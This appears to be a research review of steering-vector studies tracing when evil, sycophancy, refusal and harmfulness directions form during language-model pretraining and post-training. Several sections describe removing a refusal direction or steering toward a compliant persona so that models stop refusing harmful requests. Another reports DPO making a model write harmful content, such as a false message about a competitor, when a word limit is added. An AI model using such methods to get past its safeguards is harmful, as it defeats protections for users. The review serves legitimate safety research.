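The extraction prompt could explain this growth. One description of the evil Alex mentions "a deep, unsettling satisfaction in the pain he orchestrates". A more capable checkpoint follows the description more closely and will therefore write more sadistic text, even if the way it represents villains hasn't changed. The check against human labels was also small, with only six sadistic texts, though the labelling model identified all of them correctly.

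The labels for *sycophantic* came from a benchmark of social sycophancy. Indirectness, which means not openly addressing a problematic view, declined during Olmo 3's pretraining but not in Apertus, so the decline may depend on the training text.

### Early vectors in the finished assistant

According to the paper's abstract, the early vectors still steer the finished assistant effectively. The table shows how many points they added to Olmo 3 7B Instruct's trait scores. The last column gives the gain from a vector extracted from the assistant itself.

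| Trait | First vector | From 415B tokens | From 2.97T tokens | From the final base model | Assistant's own vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evil | 0.1 | 2.1 | 4.8 | 11.3 | 19.4 |
| Sycophantic | 4.7 | 7.2 | 11.1 | 7.1 | 20.1 |
| Impolite | 0.8 | 1.2 | 6.3 | 9.6 | 20.6 |
| Humorous | 0.2 | 0.2 | 1.3 | 1.2 | 8.6 |

The claim holds for *sycophantic*, at modest strength. All but one of its vectors, including the earliest, had a significant effect on the assistant. This fits the map, where *sycophantic* moved least.

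The case is much weaker for *evil*. None of the vectors from the first 1.25 trillion tokens, a fifth of pretraining, raised the assistant's score by more than 5.2 points. The vector from the checkpoint at 29.4 billion tokens added 20.4 points when applied to that checkpoint, but only 1.4 when applied to the assistant. *Impolite* vectors had no significant effect on the assistant until 2.97 trillion tokens, halfway through pretraining.

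The assistant's resistance to evil doesn't fully explain these small gains, because its own vector still adds 19.4 points. The early vectors must also point partly the wrong way. If steering were proportional to the part of the push along the final base direction, the earliest *evil* vector, with a cosine of 0.3, would add about 3.4 points (0.3 times 11.3), but it added only 0.1. Steering need not be proportional, since a weak push may do nothing until it passes some threshold. Even so, the result suggests that the direction present at 12.6 billion tokens needed much more pretraining before it could steer the assistant.

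The vector from the final base model is a better candidate for what the assistant inherits. For *evil*, it has 58 per cent of the effect of the assistant's own vector. For *impolite*, the figure is 47 per cent, but this is only approximate because the two measurements used different layers and strengths.

Some of the missing part could come from a change of character rather than from post-training rebuilding the direction. The base vectors here come from text about a man called Alex, and the researchers used them on an Assistant. *Personas Seem to Shape How Models Represent Behaviours* describes trait vectors extracted while a model played different characters. The representation of a trait such as assertiveness depended on the character, and the differences affected how well the vectors steered. Extracting a vector from the assistant while it writes about Alex would help to separate the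 two explanations.

### The replication on Apertus

Moskvoretskii and colleagues repeated the work on 15 checkpoints of Apertus 8B. The earliest, at 210 billion tokens, had been trained on 17 times as much text as the Olmo 3 checkpoint that yielded the first *evil* vector. The replication therefore tests whether another model has these directions and keeps them, but it cannot test whether they form very early.

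Apertus already has persona directions at the first checkpoint, where steering raised the *evil* score by 10.9 points and the *impolite* score by 22.9. The *sycophantic* score rose by 8.5 points, which was not significant, and the effect first reached significance at 630 billion tokens. Throughout the run, each checkpoint's own *evil* vector raised its *evil* score by between 11 and 44 points. The Apertus developers had filtered the training text for toxic content, so a model evidently doesn't need an unfiltered web corpus to learn about villains. Novels and news reports describe plenty of them without toxic language.

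Whether an early direction persists depends on the trait. Every *sycophantic* vector, including the earliest, steered the final base model significantly. The *evil* vectors from the first eight checkpoints, up to 2.1 trillion tokens, added only 2 to 7 points to the final base model's score, and just one of the eight results was significant. The vector from 15 trillion tokens added 14.0 points at the same strength. The *evil* direction drifted during pretraining, and post-training can't explain the difference because this comparison involves no assistant.

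In the Apertus assistant, the *impolite* and *sycophantic* vectors from 2.94 trillion tokens onwards worked well, with gains of 17 to 39 points. *Evil* vectors from anywhere in the run, including its end, had little effect at the strengths used. Moskvoretskii and colleagues describe the *evil* vectors from before 13 trillion tokens as almost ineffective, with gains from 0.03 to 9.2 points. The two later vectors did no better, at 4.8 and 4.5, so the results don't show a break at 13 trillion tokens. The two largest gains came from vectors at 420 and 840 billion tokens, which the researchers applied at twice the strength.

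The weak transfer of *evil* in Apertus is a problem for the general claim that post-training inherits a direction from pretraining rather than reconstructing it. The claim has good support for rudeness and flattery in Apertus, and fair support for *evil* in Olmo 3. For *evil* in Apertus, the weak transfer could mean that post-training kept the base direction but weakened its effect, or that the assistant now uses a different direction. Reconstruction would be the better explanation if the assistant's own *evil* vector had a large effect at the same steering strength and a low cosine with the base vector.

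### Does early formation call for early intervention?

Moskvoretskii and colleagues conclude that developers who want to prevent harmful personas should intervene during pretraining, especially in its earliest stages, for example by filtering the data. An experiment by Tice and colleagues (2026), cited by Marks and colleagues, gives some independent support for working on the pretraining text. More descriptions of badly behaved AIs in the pretraining data led to a worse-behaved assistant, and more descriptions of well-behaved AIs led to a better-behaved one.

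The case for concentrating on the earliest stages is weaker. A direction can appear early because the text that teaches it is common. The model would then keep training on such text for trillions of tokens, so filtering the first 12.6 billion might only delay the direction's appearance. The Olmo 3 vectors that best steer the assistant towards evil also come from the end of base training, after the model has trained on all the later text. A developer could test this fairly cheaply by training a small model three times, once on the full text, once with villains removed from the first few per cent, and once with villains removed from the rest, and then comparing the *evil* vectors at the end.

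## The case that post-training does the decisive work

A direction for villainous text can form early in pretraining, before there is an assistant for it to affect. Post-training creates the character that users talk to and determines how much the direction affects that character's answers. Someone who emphasizes post-training can therefore accept that an *evil* direction appears in the first 1% of Olmo 3's pretraining and still hold that the important step comes later.

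Post-training could take that step in several ways:

- It could move the assistant's usual activations along an existing direction, away from the villain's end.
- It could weaken the effect of that direction on the later layers.
- It could build a new direction for something the base model rarely does, such as refusing a request.

Moving the assistant or weakening the effect would leave the old direction in place. Moskvoretskii and colleagues interpret their results this way and write that post-training "only tunes its volume". But the volume is what matters to users. *The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026) reports that three chat models gave harmful answers to harmful questions 0.5 to 4.5 per cent of the time. The rate rose to between 65 and 89 per cent when the models were first told to play a character likely to comply. The finished models can still play harmful characters,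 but they usually don't because post-training has given them a different default character.

That default also affects safety behaviour that seems separate from character. *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models* (Zhong and Li, 2026) reports that pushing Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct towards a compliant persona cut its refusal rate on harmful requests from 97 to 2 per cent, although more than half of the resulting answers were incoherent.

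Much of this is consistent with the persona selection model, under which post-training selects the default character. The two sides disagree about whether that character consists of parts the base model already had. If it does, directions found in the base model should work in the assistant almost as well as directions found in the assistant itself.

### Truthfulness carries over and refusal mostly doesn't

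In *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (2025), Du, Li and colleagues ran this test for the truthfulness and refusal directions. They compared three versions of Llama 3.1 8B: Meta's base model, the Tülu 3 SFT model and Meta's Instruct model. They also tested a Mistral family, whose SFT model was trained on the older Tülu 2 data.

The SFT models are Tülu's, or at least use Tülu's data, but Meta did not train its Instruct models from them. Ai2 and Meta separately trained the same Llama base model, so a difference between the Tülu SFT model and Meta's Instruct model can't show what DPO or RLVR does.

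For truthfulness, each model sees four statements marked TRUE or FALSE and then judges a new one, for example about which country a city is in. The direction is the average activation at the last token for true statements minus the average for false ones. The directions from all three models are very similar. On six sets of statements, a classifier built from the base model's direction was always within four percentage points of the accuracy of one built from the chat model's own direction, and it was more accurate in eight of the twelve comparisons.

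Steering gave the same result. Let $P^-$ be the average of P(TRUE) − P(FALSE) over false statements, and $\tilde P^-$ the same average after adding the direction. The intervention effect is

$$\text{IE} = \frac{\tilde P^- - P^-}{1 - P^-}$$

which is 0 if nothing changes and 1 if the model becomes certain that the false statements are true. A matching formula covers steering from true to false. The effects of the base vector and the chat model's own vector never differed by more than 0.04.

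For refusal, Du and colleagues subtracted the average activation on 128 harmless requests from the average on 128 harmful ones. They tried every layer and token position and kept the most effective vector. Adding it should make a model refuse harmless requests. Removing it should stop a model from refusing harmful ones, which they did by subtracting the part of each activation that lies along the direction:

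$$h \leftarrow h - \hat r\,\hat r^{\mathsf T} h$$

Here $\hat r$ is the refusal vector scaled to length 1. The table gives the percentage of 100 answers that began with a phrase such as "I can't" or "I am sorry".

| Requests and intervention | Base model | Tülu 3 SFT | Meta Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful, none | 21 | 99 | 98 |
| Harmful, own vector removed | 17 | 79 | 1 |
| Harmful, base vector removed | as above | 99 | 95 |
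| Harmless, none | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Harmless, own vector added | 59 | 100 | 100 |
| Harmless, base vector added | as above | 85 | 8 |

The results for Meta's Instruct model strongly support a change during post-training. Removing the Instruct model's own vector almost eliminates refusal, while removing the base model's vector has almost no effect. Adding the base model's vector to harmless requests produces refusals only 8 per cent of the time.

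Du and colleagues conclude that the base vector generally transfers poorly to both chat models, but the Tülu figures don't fit this well. Adding the base vector made the Tülu model refuse 85 per cent of harmless requests. Removing it had no effect on refusals of harmful requests, but removal is a weak test for this model, because removing even the model's own vector left 79 per cent of refusals in place.

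The two chat models also seem to have overlapping refusal directions, though they were trained separately. The Tülu vector made Meta's Instruct model refuse 98 per cent of harmless requests, and removing it cut refusals of harmful ones from 98 to 36 per cent. Their shared base model may favour a particular way of refusing, which both rounds of training then strengthened. Or both sets of training answers may have used similar opening phrases, which are what the score counts.

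A low cosine between the two vectors may also mean that they represent different things. A chat model refuses nearly all the harmful requests and none of the harmless ones, so its vector contrasts refusing with complying. The base model refuses only a fifth of the harmful requests, so its vector must largely contrast harmful topics with harmless ones. The base vector isn't only about topics, though, since adding it made the base model refuse 59 per cent of harmless requests. Du and colleagues also added each vector at its original length, so the base vector may have been too short to have much effect on the Instruct model.

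A chat model's refusal vector can make the base model refuse. This is probably the best evidence for the view that post-training makes a new connection. The base model's later layers can already turn that vector into a refusal, but the model doesn't usually produce the vector when it receives a harmful request.

In *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training*, Labunets (2026) followed the refusal direction through the base, SFT, DPO and RLVR versions of the 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model. The direction had a negligible effect in the base model but worked after SFT. The later stages largely preserved it and strengthened its effect. Refusal therefore became steerable at SFT in this model, with little sign of the early start seen in Llama's base model.

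It isn't clear whether *evil* is more like truthfulness or refusal. In Olmo 3, the base model's *evil* vector has a little over half the effect of the assistant's own, which puts it between the two. Post-training includes thousands of examples of refusing, so a new refusal direction is unsurprising, but it includes few examples of a villain and mostly suppresses that character, so there is less reason to expect a new direction for *evil*.

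### The Assistant Axis in base models

Lu and colleagues looked for the direction of the default character. They had chat models answer the same 240 questions while playing 275 roles, from consultant to hive mind. They defined the Assistant Axis as a model's average activation when it answers as itself minus its average activation when it fully plays other roles. Adding the axis to a chat model's activations pushes the model towards its normal behaviour.

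They then took the axis from the chat versions of Gemma 2 27B and Llama 3.1 70B and used it to steer the corresponding base models. The base models continued openings such as "My job is to" and "I would describe myself as", with 400 continuations for each opening and steering strength. A language model sorted these continuations into categories.

Steering towards the Assistant produced more speakers who were therapists, consultants or other supportive professionals, and fewer with a religious or spiritual purpose. Speakers also described themselves as friendly, kind or helpful more often. Other changes differed between models. Gemma's speakers became less outgoing and less anxious, while Llama's became less creative and less curious. Lu and colleagues conclude that the Assistant derives mainly from helpful human characters in the base model, and that post-training adds other associations,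 such as being an AI.

Supporters of the persona selection model can point out that a direction taken from the finished assistant already produced helpful people, not gibberish, in the base model. The assistant therefore seems to build on characters that the base model had learned. Those who think post-training is decisive can reply that none of those characters is the Assistant. A therapist in a text has a life, a body and a profession, and doesn't answer millions of users as a computer program. If the association with AI is new, post-training may also have created the link between the assistant and the base model's ideas about AI, including rogue AI. That link would be important, and it is also what this experiment tests least well.

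Lu and colleagues infer that the AI association arrives late because it is missing from the base models' continuations. But web text that begins with "My job is to" almost always has a human author, so the openings favour human characters. Base models have learned about AI characters from science fiction. Steering them with the same axis on openings from stories about computers would show whether the axis leads to an AI assistant when the text allows for one.

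The experiment also tests only the chat model's axis on the base model, which may respond only to the part of the axis that represents helpfulness. Extracting a similar axis from the base model and adding it to the chat model would show how much of the default character the base model's axis can produce.

Another result in the same paper seems to favour pretraining more strongly. Lu and colleagues found the main axes along which the role vectors differ in Gemma's chat model and in its base model, and the two sets were nearly identical. But the base model only processed answers that the chat model had written in character. The result therefore shows that the base model distinguishes between these characters in existing text, but it might not be able to write as them equally well.

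### What changes at SFT, DPO and RLVR

Comparing a base model with a finished assistant shows that post-training changed something, but not which stage changed it. Olmo's separate checkpoints let researchers examine each stage. Moskvoretskii and colleagues took persona vectors from base checkpoints of Olmo 3 7B and added them to the model after SFT, after DPO and after RLVR.

SFT reduced the effect of the *impolite* vectors, which makes sense because its example answers are polite. It didn't reduce the effect of *evil*, which appeared to rise. The effects of *evil* and *sycophantic* fell during DPO, and RLVR reduced them only slightly further. Moskvoretskii and colleagues attribute the drop during DPO to preference pairs that penalize harmful content.

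They think *evil* probably rises at SFT because the vector is easier to extract from chat models. That could explain a rise when each vector is extracted from the model it is tested on, but not when all the vectors come from base checkpoints. The change of format is a more likely reason. The base model continues a text about Alex, whereas the SFT model answers a user in its chat format. The DPO and RLVR models use the chat format too, so the drop from SFT to DPO is easier to interpret.

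Tests of Olmo's ordinary behaviour suggest that DPO makes it less safe, although the steering evidence alone would suggest that DPO is the stage that makes it safe. Researchers ranked the values that Olmo 3 7B expressed at each stage when answering questions that implicitly force a choice between two values. The answers became more cautious during SFT and less cautious during DPO, with little change during reinforcement learning. Many of the cautious values in this test are associated with refusing, so the ranking partly measures how often the model refuses. The drop in caution during DPO fits the rise in harmful compliance that Ai2 describes.

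The most detailed evidence comes from the older OLMo 2 7B. Goodfire's *Probe-Based Data Attribution* reports that the SFT model refuses, and the DPO model often fulfils, harmful requests that also include an instruction about form. One example is a request for a message of no more than 50 words that spreads false information about a competitor. Without the word limit, both models refuse. In a test of 120 such prompts from real conversations, with 100 answers to each, compliance rose sharply from SFT to DPO. The effect was even stronger in the 32B model.

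They then traced the change to the training data with a method that resembles persona vectors. For each of 150 prompts, they ran the DPO model's harmful answer and the SFT model's refusal through the SFT model and took the difference between their average activations. They averaged these differences to get a probe. They then computed a similar difference between the preferred and rejected answers in each of the 378,000 preference pairs and ranked the pairs by cosine similarity with the probe.

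The pairs at the top of the list mostly contained requests for crude or sexual stories and mocking poems. In each, the preferred answer complied and the rejected one refused. Removing the 30,000 highest-ranked pairs and repeating DPO cut the harmful behaviour by 63 per cent. Swapping the preferred and rejected labels on the top pairs cut it by 78 per cent but slightly reduced mathematics performance. The preference data came from 20 language models, and leaving out data from the four worst cut the behaviour by 84 per cent.

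Goodfire's DPO experiment is the strongest causal evidence that post-training decides how an assistant behaves. With the same base model and SFT checkpoint, changing only the DPO data removed most of the harmful behaviour. But adding the probe to the SFT model made it comply with harmful requests, provided the formatting instruction was present. The SFT model could therefore already behave this way before DPO made the behaviour common. Goodfire didn't test whether the base model's activations contain the same direction, so the experiment can't show when in training the direction first appeared.

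Refusal can also increase during DPO. In *The Alignment Veto*, Zahraei, Tur and colleagues (2025) asked models survey questions about life and values in 16 countries in the Middle East and North Africa. On 29 questions about sensitive subjects such as gender equality and religious tolerance, Olmo 3 32B refused more often after each stage of post-training. The answers it did give did not become less accurate when compared with real surveys.

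Zahraei and colleagues also examined what models were about to answer when they refused. They compared the probabilities a model gave to the possible survey answers at its first generated token with the human responses. Averaged over their models, this hidden answer scored 0.718 for accuracy on the sensitive questions, against 0.690 for answers the models gave openly. The difference is small, but it suggests that refusal training mostly stops models from expressing knowledge they still have. A villain direction might similarly survive post-training if the new training only stops its expression.

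The next table sets the stage comparisons on Olmo side by side.

| Model | Measure | After SFT | After DPO | After RLVR | Measured by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 7B | Effect of adding base-model *evil* vectors | No fall | Falls | Falls slightly further | Moskvoretskii and colleagues |
| OLMo 2 1B | Effect of the refusal direction | Works; negligible in base model | Stronger than after SFT | Stronger than after SFT | Labunets |
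| OLMo 2 7B | Compliance with harmful requests that include a formatting instruction | Low | Much higher | – | Goodfire |
| Olmo 3 32B | Refusal of sensitive survey questions | 9.3% | 18.6% | 35.7% | Zahraei and colleagues |

### Steerability, default behaviour and compliance

These results measure different things, in models of different sizes and generations, so they can all be true. They would contradict each other if they all measured how evil the model is.

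*Steerability* is how much a model's answers change when a researcher adds a vector. *Default behaviour* is how the model answers without any intervention. *Compliance* is how often it does what a harmful request asks. A simple model with invented numbers shows how steerability can fall while the direction itself stays the same. Suppose the *evil* score depends on a quantity $z$ inside the network:

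$$\text{score} = \frac{100}{1 + e^{-z}}$$

After SFT, $z$ is normally −4, which gives a score of 1.8. Adding the *evil* vector raises $z$ by 2 and the score to 11.9, a gain of about 10 points. If DPO then lowers the normal value of $z$ to −5 and changes nothing else, the default score falls to 0.7, a barely noticeable drop. The same vector still raises $z$ by 2, but the score reaches only 4.7, a gain of 4 points. Steerability has fallen by more than half because the assistant starts further from the evil persona, even though the vector's connection to the later layers has not changed.

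DPO could also have weakened the connection, so that the vector raised $z$ by only 1. Researchers can't tell which explanation is right from one steering strength. They would have to steer each checkpoint at many strengths and compare the curves. The curve would shift sideways and keep its shape if DPO had only moved the starting point, but it would become flatter if DPO had weakened the connection. The difference matters for safety because a little fine-tuning might move the starting point back if that was all DPO had changed.

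Compliance also depends on other things. The steering tests ask harmless questions, such as how to get ahead quickly in a career, and check whether the answers turn malicious. A model that has become more compliant may give harmless career advice and still write the false message about a competitor because the user asked for it. The preference pairs that Goodfire found fit this explanation because they reward the model for going along with a tasteless request, not for showing malice. DPO could therefore make a malicious persona harder to elicit while making the assistant more likely to help a malicious user.

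Even compliance and refusal vary with the request. Olmo 3 32B refused more survey questions after DPO, while OLMo 2 became more willing to fulfil harmful requests that included a formatting instruction. OLMo 2 changed this way at both 7B and 32B, so model size alone doesn't explain the difference. Preference data could easily teach a model to refuse more of one kind of prompt and less of the other, since the two have little in common.

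The DPO results are good evidence that post-training changes what assistants do, but weaker evidence that it changes the *evil* direction. To show that the direction changes, a study would have to compare each stage's own *evil* vector with the base model's, both by cosine similarity and by their effects on the same model.

### The missing trace through Tülu 3

Tülu 3 would suit such a comparison well because its SFT, DPO and RLVR models are all public and start from a well-studied base model. No study appears to have tracked a persona or refusal direction through all three stages.

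Zahraei and colleagues provide the closest evidence. Using a sparse autoencoder, a second network that splits activations into many separate features, they found a candidate feature at the DPO stage of Tülu 3 8B that suppresses answers to sensitive questions without affecting neutral content. They also found that refusals became more concentrated on sensitive questions from SFT to DPO to the final model. However, the final model was the later Tülu 3.1, so the last step isn't part of the original Tülu 3 run.

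Other work on Tülu 3 covers only behaviour. Lambert and colleagues report average safety scores, which fell at both DPO and RLVR, and refusal rates by type of risk for the SFT, DPO and final 8B models. *Chunky Post-Training* (2026) tracks unintended behaviours that the models learned from the SFT data. DPO and RLVR strengthened some and suppressed others, with no clear pattern, but the behaviours generally didn't disappear. This is a reason not to assume that a villain direction would change steadily from stage to stage.

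*The Alignment Paradox* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) shows what a full comparison could look like, though it studies a different problem, the factual errors that models make with great confidence. It followed a Llama 3.1 8B lineage through the same sequence of base model, SFT, DPO and RLVR. SFT made the model more confident in wrong answers by narrowing the range of answers it considered, and preference training then raised that confidence further by increasing the top answer's lead over its rivals.

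Huang and colleagues also checked whether the chat format caused the errors. On 22,267 questions, the Llama 3 8B base model made 18 confident errors and its chat version made 637. When they gave the chat version plain text to complete instead of a chat prompt, it made 108. The changed weights alone raised the number sixfold, but most of the increase in this model depended on the chat format.

A study of personas in Tülu 3 would need the same check, because the step from base model to SFT changes both the weights and the usual format. Researchers could give all four models the texts about Alex, and also give the three chat models ordinary user questions. They could then steer each model at several strengths, using both the base model's *evil* vector and one extracted from the model being steered. If both vectors lost their effect at DPO, then DPO would have suppressed the character. If the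 base vector lost its effect but the model's own vector kept a strong one, post-training would have built or substantially changed a direction. The case for post-training still lacks that result for *evil*.

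## When a direction counts as formed

Two groups have dated directions related to misbehaviour in the same model, Olmo 3 7B, and their dates differ by a factor of about thirty. Moskvoretskii and colleagues could steer the model with an *evil* vector from step 3,000 of pretraining. In *Harmfulness Directions in OLMo*, Maruyama and Pace found that their directions became useful for steering only from about step 100,000.

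Olmo 3 7B trains on about 4.2 million tokens per step, so it reaches 21 billion tokens at step 5,000. The table converts the other dates the same way.

| Step | Tokens | Share of base training | What first works |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | 12.6B | 0.2% | Steering a checkpoint with its own *evil* vector |
| 7,000 | 29.4B | 0.5% | The same, by the stricter statistical standard |
| 80,000 | 336B | 5.5% | Classifying prompts in post-trained models with a harmfulness direction |
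| 100,000 | 419B | 6.9% | Steering the finished assistant with a harmfulness direction |

The steering dates differ by a factor of 33, or 14 with the stricter date for *evil*. Both fall within the first tenth of base training, so neither is evidence that post-training created the direction. The gap matters more to a developer who hopes to filter the training text before a direction forms. The developer would have to clean about 13 billion tokens if the earlier date is right, and about 420 billion if the later one is.

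### Directions for harmful requests

Maruyama and Pace published an exploratory report on a forum. Their directions separate types of request rather than types of character. The harmful requests come from the seven most common categories in BeaverTails, a dataset sorted by type of harm: discrimination, drug abuse, financial crime, hate speech, non-violent crime, privacy violation and violence. They used 1,000 prompts from each category to build the direction and about 150 to test it. The harmless prompts come from Alpaca, a dataset of everyday instructions, and they used the same ones at every checkpoint.

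The direction for a category is the average activation at layer 15 on its harmful prompts minus the average on harmless ones. The model doesn't have to generate any text, so this works even at step 0. The 39 checkpoints are densest at the start, with one every 1,000 steps up to step 9,000. The spacing later widens to 100,000 steps, and the series stops at step 900,000, although the main pretraining run continued to step 1,413,814. The series resumes with mid-training and continues to the finished assistant.

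Maruyama and Pace first used the directions as classifiers and measured their AUROC, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect separation. In an earlier draft of the report, they put the AUROC at about 0.9 or more from the earliest checkpoints, including near initialization.

A rough calculation shows how a network with random weights can score so well. Suppose each word $w$ has a random vector $e_w$, and ignore whatever the untrained layers add. A prompt's average activation is then a mix of its word vectors, and the difference between the two classes is

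$$v \approx \sum_w (f_w^{+} - f_w^{-})\,e_w$$

where $f_w^{+}$ and $f_w^{-}$ are the shares of the harmful and harmless text that the word makes up. Random vectors in thousands of dimensions are almost at right angles to each other. The score of a new prompt, in which the word has share $f_w$, is therefore roughly

$$v \cdot h \approx \sum_w f_w\,(f_w^{+} - f_w^{-})\,\lVert e_w\rVert^2$$

This is a weighted count of words associated with harmful prompts. A prompt containing "steal" gets a high score if "steal" was more common in the harmful prompts, even if the network doesn't represent the concept of stealing.

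To remove this shortcut, Maruyama and Pace had a language model rewrite the test prompts in different words with the same meaning. The early AUROC fell to between 0.6 and 0.8 in some categories, which is still too high for an untrained network, and stayed near the maximum for violence and privacy. The rewriting may have left a clue to which prompts were harmful, because the instructions for harmful prompts required the same average length and punctuation as the harmful training prompts, while those for harmless prompts did not mention either.

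Some early checkpoints still scored surprisingly well on prompts from other datasets. The results made sense only when each harmless prompt kept the structure of a harmful one and changed just the harmful content. On these pairs, the untrained network scored an AUROC of 0.5 to 0.7, according to the earlier draft, and the score then rose fairly steadily during training. High early scores returned when the harmless prompts were also phrased differently. A classifier can evidently separate the classes by sentence structure as well as by vocabulary, so its onset date means little unless the two sets of text match in both.

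Maruyama and Pace repeated the classification test with truthfulness, using true and false statements about cities. The AUROC started lower than it had for harmfulness and rose during pretraining without the same dips. This is probably because true and false statements about cities use much the same words, which leaves fewer surface cues to classify by, rather than because the model learns about harm before truth. Maruyama and Pace favour an explanation of this kind, and they suspect that surface cues inflate the truthfulness scores too, because the early rise is so fast.

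### Three blocks of similar directions

The harmfulness direction keeps changing during training. Maruyama and Pace compared it across all pairs of checkpoints and found three blocks of checkpoints, with high cosine similarity within each. The first covers early and middle pretraining, the second covers late pretraining and the finished base model, and the third covers SFT, DPO and the final assistant. The largest single shift comes between the base model and SFT. Uneven spacing between checkpoints could exaggerate the boundaries between blocks. This is less likely for the boundary between the first two blocks, where the surrounding checkpoints are evenly spaced, but Maruyama and Pace can't rule it out for the shift at SFT.

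All seven categories shift at nearly the same times. The average activation on *harmless* prompts also changes most at those times, so much of the movement probably has nothing to do with harm. Training seems to reorganize the whole residual stream in a few bursts, moving every direction with it. A direction unrelated to harm, such as one separating formal from informal writing, would be a good control. If it settled at the same step as the harmfulness direction, that step would mark a change in the whole network rather than the formation of the harmfulness concept.

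The directions for the seven harm categories never merge into one. Violence and non-violent crime stay close to the general direction, which pools all seven categories, while privacy stays far from it. This pattern is partly visible at step 0, so vocabulary must explain some of it. SFT moves privacy and hate speech somewhat closer to the general direction.

Maruyama and Pace also took directions from one checkpoint and used them to classify prompts at others. Directions from steps 1,000 and 10,000 worked well throughout pretraining but less well in the post-trained models. Directions from about step 80,000 onward worked in both. Directions from the post-trained models began to classify well at pretraining checkpoints from about the same step.

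These tests used the original prompts, which still contained the telltale words. Even the direction from the untrained network reached a high AUROC at late checkpoints, so a high score here is weak evidence of a shared concept. The failures are more informative, because the early directions no longer picked out the telltale words well in the post-trained models, even though the same words were available. By about 336 billion tokens, the direction seems to have reached coordinates that remain usable after post-training.

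### What could explain the thirtyfold gap

For the steering tests, Maruyama and Pace added directions from six checkpoints to the finished assistant and measured how often it refused. The questions were a balanced mix of harmful and harmless, and the assistant normally refused about 31 per cent of them. The earliest directions produced nonsense or had no reliable effect. Directions from step 100,000 onwards changed the refusal rate predictably but modestly, and those from the post-trained models had much larger effects.

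The two studies differ in several ways that could affect the date.

| Difference | *Evil* vector | Harmfulness direction | Has anyone tested it as a cause? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source text | Text that each checkpoint writes in character | Fixed requests that the model reads | No |
| Measured effect | Judge's score for evil | Refusal rate | No |
| Scaling to activation length | Always | With and without | Yes; scaling did not make the early directions reliable |
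| Layer | 16 | 15 | No |
| Model steered | The checkpoint that supplied the vector | The finished assistant | Yes, for *evil*; most of the early effect disappears |
| Base checkpoints that supplied vectors | 15 | At most six | No |

The model being steered is probably the most important difference. The early *evil* vectors that Moskvoretskii and colleagues extracted had little effect on the finished assistant. They also had little effect on the DPO model, one stage earlier. The vector from step 3,000 added 0.01 points and the one from step 99,000 added 0.4. No vector from the first 1.25 trillion tokens added more than 5.5 points, but every vector from 2.97 trillion tokens onwards added more than 7.

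If Moskvoretskii and colleagues had steered only the DPO model, they might reasonably have dated a useful *evil* vector to about 3 trillion tokens, seven times the token count for harmfulness. Which direction appears first therefore depends on the model being steered, and the thirtyfold gap is not evidence that *evil* forms before harmfulness.

A direction can work on its own checkpoint hundreds of billions of training tokens before it works on the assistant, because transfer also requires the assistant's later layers to respond to the direction from the earlier checkpoint.

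Using refusal as the measured behaviour could add to the delay. A base model rarely refuses anything, so Maruyama and Pace needed a post-trained model for their measure. Post-training presumably linked refusal to whatever represented harmful requests at the end of base training. An early direction that pointed elsewhere might represent harmful requests well in its own checkpoint and still fail to trigger refusal in the post-trained model.

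Refusal also makes the result harder to interpret as a sign of misalignment. Pushing the assistant *towards* harmfulness made it refuse more, in some cases nearly everything, while pushing it the other way reduced refusals only modestly. The direction seems to signal to the later layers that a request is suspect, which is almost the opposite of making the assistant malicious. Maruyama and Pace treat refusal as a proxy and cite work by Zhao and colleagues, who found that models represent harmfulness and refusal separately.

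Maruyama and Pace directly tested only one technical cause, scaling, and it didn't make the early directions reliable. But their steering strengths may still not be comparable to those of Moskvoretskii and colleagues, who used a coefficient of about 0.5 for *evil*. Maruyama and Pace used coefficients from 1 to 2, both positive and negative. If a coefficient of 1 in their scaled version meant a push as long as a typical activation, even their weakest push was about twice as strong as the one used for *evil*. Testing weaker pushes at the early checkpoints would be an easy check.

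The date of step 100,000 is also imprecise. For another comparison, Maruyama and Pace chose six checkpoints, none of them between step 0 and step 100,000. If they steered with the same six, useful harmfulness directions could have appeared anywhere in that interval, including before step 3,000. The thirtyfold gap would then come mostly from the choice of checkpoints.

The layers are adjacent, so the choice of layer probably matters little for the comparison, though it could still affect both dates. Maruyama and Pace picked layer 15 because it classified best in the finished assistant, but it may not suit the model at step 3,000.

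The source text is harder to rule out as a cause of the delay. *Evil* vectors are computed by contrasting malicious and kind answers to the same situations, whereas harmfulness directions are computed by contrasting prompts about crimes with prompts about everyday tasks, which also differ in topic and style. *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (2026) cites earlier findings that the success of steering varies with the concept, prompt template, dataset and layer, and often depends more on the dataset than on the model. Building a harmfulness direction from matched pairs of prompts at each checkpoint would show how much of the delay comes from the data.

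### Concepts that a model can express before it can be steered

CrystalCoder, one of the open LLM360 models, seems to give a third, much later date, because She and colleagues could steer it towards anger only after about 68 per cent of the training steps. They conclude that a model can represent a concept long before anyone can steer it with that concept.

Their measurements support a narrower claim, that the ability to write angry text on request appeared early. They also multiplied a vector for each emotion with the model's activations on new prompts, which gives a score for how strongly the two align. For anger, the two aligned little before 48 per cent of pretraining, but after 68 per cent the scores in the higher layers exceeded 0.8. A clear linear direction for anger therefore appeared at about the time steering began to work, and the earlier ability to write angry text must have relied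 on something this vector didn't capture.

This is the reverse of the harmfulness results, where classification succeeded from the start and steering came later. The prompts may explain part of the contrast. She and her colleagues ended their prompts with a phrase such as "The intensity of anger is:" and recorded the activations at the last token. The wording at that point is almost the same for every emotion, so the network has to carry the relevant information forward from earlier in the prompt, which an untrained network would do badly. But the prompts name the emotion just before the end, so the vector may partly represent the word "anger" rather than the feeling.

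She and colleagues also built vectors from correct and incorrect answers to four sets of exam-style questions. Adding these vectors at early checkpoints made the model less accurate. On OpenBookQA, a set of elementary science questions, the steered model did not outperform the unsteered one until 65 per cent of the way through training. This happened at 90 per cent on RACE, a reading test, and at 98 and 99 per cent on the two parts of ARC, another science benchmark. The point at which steering began to help therefore varied by about a third of the training run, even with one model and one general method.

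All these dates are uncertain because they may depend on the steering strength. In *Linear Steerability in Language Models*, the published version of the study, She, Li and colleagues (2025) report that steering had the clearest effects at a coefficient of about 10 for the Crystal models and about 3 for Amber, another LLM360 model. They did not investigate why. If the best coefficient differs threefold between models, it could also differ between checkpoints of one model. Some of the sudden rise at 68 per cent might then have occurred because the fixed coefficient happened to suit that checkpoint.

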